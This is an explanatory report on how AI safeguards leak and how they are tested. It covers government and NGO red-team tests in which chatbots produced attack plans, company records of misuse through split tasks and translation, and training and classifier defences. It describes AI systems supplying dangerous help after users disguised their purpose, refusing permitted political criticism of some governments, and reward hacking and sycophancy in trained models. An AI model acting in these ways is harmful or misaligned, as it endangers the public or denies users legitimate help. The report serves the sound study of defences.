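A test of a live product covers all its safeguards at once. Most laboratory experiments, like OpenAI's main safety tests, use a model alone. They can therefore count a leak that an output classifier would have blocked, or miss a leak elsewhere in the product, such as in the school's search panel.

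Researchers have much less control in live tests than in a laboratory, where they can fix the model version, repeat each request hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. A customer may not know which version answered, and the company can replace the model or adjust a filter overnight. If the assistant refuses a student on Monday and helps him on Tuesday, the cause could be his wording, a new model, a stored memory or chance, and nobody can repeat the test once the company has withdrawn Monday's model.

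### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes two scenarios chosen with the help of experts: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified the platforms only by letter in the results.

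All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Each platform also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got around these safeguards every time, using techniques it describes as common.

The safeguards therefore detected a problem in every test but did not prevent the outcome. The testers could keep trying, and this gave them an advantage even against a safeguard that stops most attempts.

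GAO checked the plans more thoroughly than most laboratory studies check harmful answers. It did its own research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts. The experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO found errors in the plans, such as roads in the wrong place, but still considered them viable.

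ABC News also reports that GAO tested each platform only once. One successful attempt to get a platform to fail proves that failure is possible, which matters a great deal when the harm is this severe. But it provides very little evidence of how often the platform fails, because one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 100% or of about one in 40. The tests also can't be used to rank the platforms, because each one faced only one of the two scenarios.

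GAO's tests show that complete products can supply content their safeguards are meant to block. GAO sensibly withheld the model details and some of the results to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether translation, splitting or some other route defeated a given safeguard.

#### Old information, newly combined

GAO states that the information was not new but that the platforms combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If so, the uplift came from selecting and assembling public facts.

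GAO's summary does not explain how GAO arrived at "weeks or months". GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its own staff may be better than most people at getting and judging information. Someone with a plan may also be unable to carry it out. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

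#### The companies' replies

The full GAO report includes letters from all four companies. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Anthropic does not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Anthropic wrote that it takes the finding seriously but cannot verify it. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google continues to improve its models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

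Google's point is fair, since a test from April is weak evidence about a model released in November. But a company that frequently updates its models can say the same about almost any outside test, and GAO's redactions prevent anyone else from checking whether the updates helped. If GAO repeated the tests on the current models, the results would settle more than the letters do.

Anthropic's concession is the most informative reply. OpenAI's policy makes no exception for a claimed good purpose when the content is dangerous. Under a policy like that, a product that produces dangerous content because a user falsely claims a good purpose violates its own rules.

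Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks.

### Ten chatbots and hints of violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on a study that is more informative about differences between products. In November and December 2025, the researchers tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they used accounts in the name of 13-year-old boys. The study, published in March 2026, covers 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot if each gave the same number.

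On average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, but the chatbots varied widely. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, a difference of about two responses out of 72. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. The average across all ten assistants was only 12%, so the other nine must have averaged about 5%. My AI therefore refused fairly often but seldom tried to talk the user out of violence. Counting only refusals would have made My AI look more like Claude than it was.

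The spread across products is stronger evidence than the average because it shows that better behaviour was possible with the technology of the time. It does not show what the better products did differently. Perplexity is built around web search, which lowered refusals in several laboratory experiments, but its result could equally be due to its model, its instructions or a lack of filters.

#### Did earlier messages change later answers?

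The study is directly relevant to whether an assistant takes account of intent that a user revealed earlier. CCDH, quoted in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, says the researchers posed as users planning attacks before they asked about locations and weapons. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, their prompts included clues such as racist remarks and antisemitic terms.

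Many of the later questions would be ordinary in another conversation. ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to users who had shown an interest in school violence. A parent of a new pupil might want the same maps, which schools often publish. A filter that checked only the last message would have found nothing in it to block.

OpenAI's policy does not excuse the answer just because the map is public, as the spherical-bomb example shows. But the user in the study may have only hinted at his purpose, and the example does not show how strong a hint must be.

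Perplexity helped every time, so the intent shown in earlier messages evidently did not stop it. Claude often discouraged the user, which suggests that it did use the clues, since an assistant would be unlikely to discourage a parent from finding the school office. But some of the final questions may have been alarming enough on their own to prompt that response. The published results do not include answers to the same final questions after an innocent opening, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the earlier messages.

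In one reply, Copilot said it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice about rifles. This suggests that assistants' failures did not always come from missing the danger. Xu and colleagues similarly found in the laboratory that a model can detect a harmful message without refusing it.

Harmless control prompts would also have shown whether the safer products refused ordinary questions about schools and synagogues from parents and worshippers. Gizmodo's reporter found the results "eyebrow-raising" but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The 72 responses per chatbot are weaker evidence than 72 independent responses would be, because responses to the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

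Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said that they had introduced new models since the tests.

GAO tested Claude a few months later and obtained an attack plan from it, as it did from the other three. The two results are compatible because CCDH and CNN counted how often chatbots helped across a range of scenarios, while GAO tested whether a determined person could eventually succeed. The CCDH and CNN figure is the better guide to what an impulsive teenager would get from a chatbot, and GAO's result is more relevant to someone prepared to spend 12 hours on the task.

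### When the harm is lost speech

An assistant can also be inconsistent by refusing some users what it gives to others. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, examined this in a study released on 16 July 2026. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the board gave ten commercial models seven kinds of request for political criticism. The requests included writing a critical pamphlet, composing a limerick and giving reasons to join a protest.

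The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude, for example, wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

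The design resembles a paired experiment in which only the target of the task changes. The pairs are not exact, because leaders differ in many ways besides the laws that protect them. But the two kings are a fairly close match, and Claude treated them differently.

The board's requests came from a user in Australia, where the restrictions do not apply. That makes it difficult for a company to defend some of these refusals as protection for the user, as it might if the user were in Thailand and could face prosecution for distributing such a pamphlet. The board warned that such refusals extend "the long arm of restrictive governments" into free countries. A demonstrator in Brisbane, for instance, might get no help with a leaflet about events in China.

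The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data or that the companies may have weighed legal and commercial risks. Better training examples might correct an absorbed bias, but a company that has chosen to be cautious about certain governments should say so in its policy so that users can object.

The same story mentions a second study, which researchers at American universities published in *Nature* in May. They asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. ChatGPT answered in both languages, so comparing refusal rates would not have revealed the difference. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the answers, but concluded that training data shaped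 by governments can affect models built elsewhere.

These findings complicate efforts to stop leaks by making assistants more cautious. If a model already treats certain governments as a sensitive subject, training it to refuse that subject by every route would make its behaviour more consistent but leave its users worse off. A provider should check that the direct refusal is justified before extending it to indirect routes.

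### What companies find in their own records

Tests by outsiders show what a product can be made to do, while company records show what people have actually tried. The public sees only the cases that a company detected and chose to publish.

#### An espionage campaign divided into tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Claude and divided the work into tasks. Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst told the US national cyber director, in a letter published by Hassan's office, that the attacks succeeded against several targets. In one case, Claude found an organisation's internal services, mapped its network and identified its most valuable systems, including databases.

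A company that hires someone to test its security might ask for the same three steps. Here they were harmful because the network's owner had not given permission, which Claude could not tell from the requests themselves. The case shows that people divide tasks this way outside the laboratory too, and that a single provider can sometimes see enough of a divided task to reconstruct it.

The senators asked whether the White House knew of similar incidents, and Cybersecurity Dive received no immediate response from the cyber director's office.

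#### Refused plans and edited reports

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes several operations that used ChatGPT for part of their work. OpenAI observes that the groups behind such operations usually combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages.

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on a wider programme of covert operations. Those reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. They also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves.

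Editing reports about a campaign is a different kind of help from planning the campaign. The user had already written the reports, so editing them probably added little to the operation. OpenAI's transformation exception rests on this reasoning. The edits also gave OpenAI evidence it might not have had if the model had refused. However, this benefit depended on someone at OpenAI examining the account, since the model did nothing to stop the user, whom OpenAI eventually banned.

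The refusal withheld one company's help but did not prevent the campaign, so a refusal rate for one product overstates how much the refusals protect the people such campaigns target. The refusal may still have been useful, because a plan from a more capable model might have been more effective.

#### Translation in the service of fraud

Translation appears repeatedly in OpenAI's cases. One group posed as law firms that could recover money for victims of earlier scams. Its members used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Another group ran a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. It used ChatGPT to translate manipulative messages and to pass instructions between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

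As with propaganda, the harm falls on other readers, so it hardly matters that the fraudster already has the text. But a translated letter about legal fees looks much like ordinary business letters, and refusing to translate all such letters would penalise many honest firms. A rule about translation is therefore unlikely to catch this kind of fraud.

The pattern across an account can reveal far more than a single conversation. Some of the people behind the dating scam told ChatGPT that they worked as scammers, in one case when asking for tax advice. A check on the whole account could connect that admission to a translation request in another conversation.

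OpenAI is careful about how much harm it attributes to these groups. The dating scam may have been defrauding hundreds of people a month, but the estimate comes mainly from what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify. In an influence operation, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the posting accounts' popularity mattered more than the text. Two products could therefore deliver the same restricted content equally often and contribute to very different amounts of harm.

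#### Banned users who return

Banning an account does not stop a user who opens another one. Security Management reports that before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had banned the attacker for breaking its usage policies. OpenAI had judged that the violations did not show "credible and imminent planning" and so did not meet its threshold for informing the police. The attacker opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT before the shooting.

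The family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker information and guidance and that the company knew of the planning but did not act. After the attack, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that it would strengthen its systems for detecting attempts to evade its safeguards and prioritize identifying the most dangerous offenders.

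## Tests of training that judges the answer instead of the request

A ban takes effect only after the model has answered, whereas training can change the answer for everyone at once. Models can learn to refuse certain phrasings rather than certain content, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a training method aimed at this weakness. OpenAI's method scores the answer instead of classifying the request, while Google DeepMind's trains the model to respond to a disguised request as it does to the plain one.

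### Reasoning about a written policy

Refusal training rewards a model for complying with safe requests and refusing unsafe ones, so it learns to make a yes-or-no decision about each request.

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a request, tells a model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, so the model has to recall the policy.

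OpenAI used this method for its o1 and o3 models, but o3 could still be inconsistent. In OpenAI's example, two questions ask for exactly the same information about setting off fireworks, but one reads like a technical exercise and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. o3 answered the technical version in full and refused the other, correctly citing the rule against such instructions in its reasoning. A model can therefore reason carefully about a policy and still treat two phrasings differently if it uses the policy mainly to classify the request.

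*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a version in which a weaker model learns from a stronger model's reasoning. It attributes some of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model, meaning the model before this training.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but gives the model three choices instead of two. The model can answer fully, give general guidance that stays within the policy, or refuse and suggest a safe alternative.

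The main change comes in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and learns from their scores. One scoring model rates how well an answer follows the policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance. Another rates its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering something useful instead. The reward is the product of the two scores.

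Suppose a student asks the school's assistant for the answer to question 12. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct option | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says only that it cannot help | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains the method | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Explains the method and hints at the option | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Neither refusing nor giving the answer away scores highest any longer, but the hint scores slightly higher than the fully safe explanation. OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of its policy, yet multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation. How strictly the model follows the policy therefore depends on how heavily the scoring model penalises borderline answers.

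OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for it. The new one is based on the outcome, specifically whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. It keeps the wording-based rule that the model should refuse a user who clearly states a harmful intent.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

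The best-controlled test compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other training data the same, and varied only the type of safety training. It gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each. A model graded the answers and classified each prompt's apparent intent as benign, dual-use or malicious.

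The version trained with safe completions gave safe answers to dual-use prompts more often than the other version did. The two were about equally safe overall on benign and malicious prompts, although the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less severe.

Safe answers also became more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 4, their scores rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts probably isn't a risk, because a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply with safety information scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3.

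OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful for every type of intent. These differences are larger than those in the controlled test, but they can't all be attributed to safe-completion training because the two models also differ in their data, architecture and general ability.

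#### Less severe failures

When the models trained with safe completions gave unsafe answers, they tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe-completion training left the rate of safe answers unchanged but raised helpfulness by about half a point.

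The share of severe failures could fall just because the model produced more mild ones, so OpenAI also measured severity across all answers, safe and unsafe, and found the same shift towards less harmful failures. This matters for leaks because a refusal-trained model that misjudges a request tends to answer it completely, while the new training gives the model a reason to leave out the most dangerous details even when it helps the user.

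#### Human ratings

OpenAI had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement.

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe completions | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
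| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers saw a much clearer difference in helpfulness than in safety. In the controlled comparison, the average safety rating rose only from 2.51 to 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Between o3 and GPT-5, that share fell by half.

### Which indirect routes OpenAI tested

The results on dual-use prompts are relevant to requests that hide or omit their purpose, but OpenAI did not run a paired test with thousands of requests, each phrased both innocently and suspiciously. The fireworks questions are a single pair that illustrates the problem.

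OpenAI reported no separate results for translation, summary, file search, tool output, memory or partial requests. There is reason to expect some benefit on the first few, because a scoring model that looks for restricted content can find it in a translation as well as in a direct answer, and the reward does not depend on how the content got there. But the model might still reveal restricted content from the school's shared folder if few of its training examples involved retrieved documents. The policy must also specify when a translation is acceptable. Otherwise, a scoring model that receives only an answer key in English would penalise the assistant for translating the teacher's own copy.

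OpenAI later tested its models' actions and found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding harmful actions. These tests extend the idea of safe completion to tool use, but they do not compare the same content across routes.

### Other ways to move beyond refusal phrases

Experiments on open models support OpenAI's view that refusal training teaches models to react to wording. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the responses in a safety training set into a stock refusal sentence and an explanation of what was wrong with the request, then trained models on one part or both.

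When trained on responses with both the stock sentence and an explanation, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding questions in one test. When trained on only the explanations, it answered 71%, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The model answered 80% of the harmless questions when the explanations named the specific harmful act, and 66% when they referred vaguely to "such a request". Models seem to learn which words to avoid from the stock sentence, and more about the harm itself from a specific explanation.

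Leaving out the stock sentence made almost no difference on requests designed to get round safeguards. The two Llama versions complied with an average of 20% and 21% of these requests across four benchmarks. Kim and Kim's change therefore reduces over-refusal much more than it reduces leaks.

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to adopt a "helpful yet safe role" instead of imitating refusals. Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with 54.0% of harmless requests after this training, compared with 30.0% after ordinary safety training. The method made almost no difference for one other model, and the best reported result was 66.4%, which leaves about a third of harmless requests without a full answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal state while it is answering, to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

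### Consistency training

Consistency training does not need to score the answer, because it uses the model's own response to a plain request as the standard. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired plain harmful requests with versions disguised by added text, such as a role-play. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. These pairs nearly meet the definition of a leak, but the researchers did not check whether each answer was usable.

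They tested two variants:

- Matching outputs: the model answers the plain request, and the researchers train it to give that same answer to the disguised version. Chua and colleagues had introduced this method to make models less easily swayed by hints in a question.
- Matching internal states: the researchers train the model so that its internal state on the disguised request resembles its state on the plain one. They compare the states only over the words with which both versions end.

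Matching internal states resembles the experiment in which Xu and colleagues restored refusals by substituting the internal state from a direct statement. Here the model learns to produce a similar state itself, so the direct version isn't needed after training.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as percentages. The last row is for ordinary training on refusals written by an older Gemini model.

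| Training | Harmful requests fulfilled (ClearHarm) | Harmful requests fulfilled (WildguardTest) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Matching outputs | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Matching internal states | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

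Output matching almost eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Those requests are written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues chose settings that favoured safety and trained without harmless examples. They expect that adding such examples would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

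Training on the older model's refusals worked nearly as well and caused fewer unnecessary refusals on WildJailbreak. On the small Gemma 3 4B, it worked far better, reducing harmful answers on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while matching outputs reduced them only to 33.7%. The main advantage of consistency training is therefore convenience. When a developer changes its policy and retrains the model on plain requests, it can generate new examples automatically instead of rewriting thousands of old ones.

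Neither variant has an obvious advantage on translated requests. An English request and its Hindi translation share almost no words, so there is hardly any common text on which to match internal states. Matching outputs could work, but the developer would have to decide which language the copied answer should use. Irpan and colleagues tested only added or rearranged text and reported no results for translation, search, tools or memory.

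#### Copying a mistake to every phrasing

Consistency training relies on the model handling the plain request correctly. If it doesn't, training extends the error to other phrasings. The assistants that declined to criticise certain governments would decline more consistently, and a model that wrongly supplies restricted content would supply it more reliably. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data to avoid the second problem, but this works only for mistakes the developer recognises.

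A third kind of error comes from pairing requests that should get different answers, such as a student's request for the answer key and the teacher's request for a French version of it. If the developer treats the translation request as just a disguised request for the key, the training will remove a distinction the policy intends.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Matching internal states reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its test instead of doing the task, by an average of 55.2 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, by 18.8 points. Matching outputs reduced reward hacking by 48.5 points and increased sycophancy by 10.0 points, though the increase in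 sycophancy could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani suggest that a fault survives training if it is stable. The sycophantic models gave much the same flattering reply however the question changed, while reward hacking took many forms. Irpan and colleagues had found that both variants generally reduced sycophancy, but their models were mostly not sycophantic on the plain questions.

Refusal also weakened slightly. The faulty models' average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.003 out of 1 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. These are artificial models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants, but it is still a good reason to retest for leaks after training, including on requests the training was not meant to affect.

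#### Learning from the model's current answers

Matching outputs uses fixed examples, and a model may memorise them without learning the general rule. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write a new answer to the disguised request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer. The training penalises words that the model finds much more likely than the copy does:

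log *p*(word | disguised request) − log *p*(word | plain request)

For example, if the model gives a word a probability of 50% and the copy gives it 1%, the penalty is about 5.6 bits. If both give it 50%, there is no penalty. The model therefore gets feedback on its current mistakes rather than on a list prepared in advance.

On a fixed set of disguised requests, this newer method and matching outputs both worked almost perfectly. They differed when the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each protected model. With matching outputs, the attacker succeeded on about 12% of harmful behaviours for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% with the newer method. The paper's summary gives a worse average for matching outputs than its detailed results do, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear.

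The newer method also did less damage to other abilities. Matching outputs reduced another model, gpt-oss-20b, to below 10% accuracy on three general tests, while the newer method preserved much more of its accuracy. But the newer method takes more computing power and still depends on the original model handling the plain request properly.

Other researchers are extending consistency training to more situations. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two ways to match a model's internal workings and tests them on new problems, including conversations in which a hostile user keeps pressuring the model over several turns. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), earlier applications covered sycophancy, jailbreaks and models drifting from their assigned persona.

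### Can a model judge an answer without counting earlier ones?

Judging answers one at a time does not solve the problem of partial requests. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines the usual goal of safety training as an answer that complies with the written rules for a given prompt. Each time a student asks for an explanation of a single algebra method, the explanation meets that standard. Safe-completion training may even make the student's task easier, because it rewards the model for giving a partial answer instead of refusing.

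The experiments on divided tasks support this objection. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, refused nearly all of DecompBench's harmful tasks when given them whole but completed most of them when they were split into parts. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the combined answers of GPT-5.2, a later model in the series, were useful despite its partial refusals.

Consistency training has the same gap. It needs a plain version of each request that the model refuses, and a request for one harmless-looking part of a larger task has no such version. A developer could pair the whole conversation with a direct request for the final result, but Irpan and colleagues did not test such pairs.

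The objection is weaker when the earlier messages are visible, since a scoring model can read them too, but the result also depends on how the reward accounts for earlier answers. Suppose the safety score starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 for each of the twenty test answers that the student has after a reply. Stating an answer scores 1 for helpfulness, and explaining the method scores 0.7. Late in the conversation, even a harmless explanation scores badly for safety, because the student already has the earlier answers. If the developer multiplies the two scores and rewards each reply separately, stating the answer earns more reward until the eighteenth question, and the model learns to give away 17 of the 20.

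When the parts arrive in separate conversations, the product has to give the model the earlier history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which a separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context in its answers. In difficult tests spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model still fails. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

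The summaries count against the claim that safe-completion training must ignore the past, but their scope is narrow. In May 2026 they covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. They also record signs of danger, not everything the assistant has supplied. A user who asks twenty ordinary questions may therefore not trigger a note, even though one who mentions a wish to hurt someone might.

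OpenAI also tied GPT-6 Astra's answers to a user's history by training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. This lets the model be stricter with a few people without refusing the same questions from everyone else, but it helps only after OpenAI has flagged the user.

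## Tests of filters and monitors that look at outputs and across messages

Filters and monitors work outside the model and can flag such users as well as individual answers. What they can catch depends largely on how much text they process.

| What the safeguard reads | What it could catch at the school | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | A reply that labels the correct option for each question | A bare row of twenty letters |
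| The answer and the request | The same row of letters, after a request for the key | Twenty requests for one answer each |
| The whole conversation | Twenty answers in a row | The same twenty answers in separate conversations |
| The whole account | Twenty separate conversations | A second account, or a classmate's |

### Classifiers trained from written rules

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" here is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, separate from the document that describes Claude's character. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers turned such a list into training data. The rules on chemistry, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with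 acquiring controlled chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translate, reword and disguise these examples, and train the classifiers on all the versions. When the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The original system had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The output classifier read only the answer and updated its estimate of harm with every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop an answer partway through. During testing, a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had detected a problem. Testers therefore need to check the software around a classifier as well as the classifier's accuracy.

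In automated tests with disguised requests about chemical weapons, the model blocked 95% of attacks with classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger on chemistry questions, which affects the teachers and students who ask them.

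Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier version of their system. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The best evidence of resistance to human attackers comes from a different system than the one with the low refusal rate.

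The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that this would be of limited use for a process with many steps. If a user has an independent 60% chance of getting detailed help with each of ten steps, they get it for all ten only 0.6% of the time. However, they might find the missing steps in a book or get them from another model.

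### Judging the answer with its request

Further testing found answers that looked harmless to a classifier that had not processed the request. The row of twenty letters also looks harmless on its own, because only the request shows that it is an answer key. Glukhov and colleagues had acknowledged that their proof about coded replies did not cover checks that examine both sides of a conversation, and Anthropic switched to a check of that kind.

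In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the messages that led to it. This took more computation, so they added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. The table compares four versions. A "serious weakness" is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

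| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's lower rate of weaknesses could be due to chance, since testers found only two in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original system. Testers found eight in about 993,000 attempts across the three newer versions, which is better evidence of an improvement. The comparison is still imperfect because the questions and rewards changed between tests.

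Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final refusal rate as 87% lower than the original. This figure compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 study. In the table, the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction is about a third. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

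Most of the reduction in computation came from checking in two stages and from more efficient models and software. The final version then cut the remaining computation to about an eighth by using a probe as the first check. A probe is a simple formula that estimates harm from the model's internal state. The model has already computed this state to write its answer, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such quick first checks to a 2001 method for finding objects in images and credits that method with quickly rejecting most of the images that contained nothing of interest.

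The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final version. Outside experts had found such methods against the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

These classifiers suit translation, summary and search well, but Anthropic built them for a narrow set of very severe harms. A school would need its own examples and rules to protect an answer key, and the rules would have to let a teacher get the key translated.

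### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Even a good exchange classifier has little to detect in the answer to one harmless-looking question. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a "sequential monitor", which reads a conversation as it grows and judges whether the tasks together serve a harmful goal. They tested monitors on DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks that they had split into parts, with people checking the splits.

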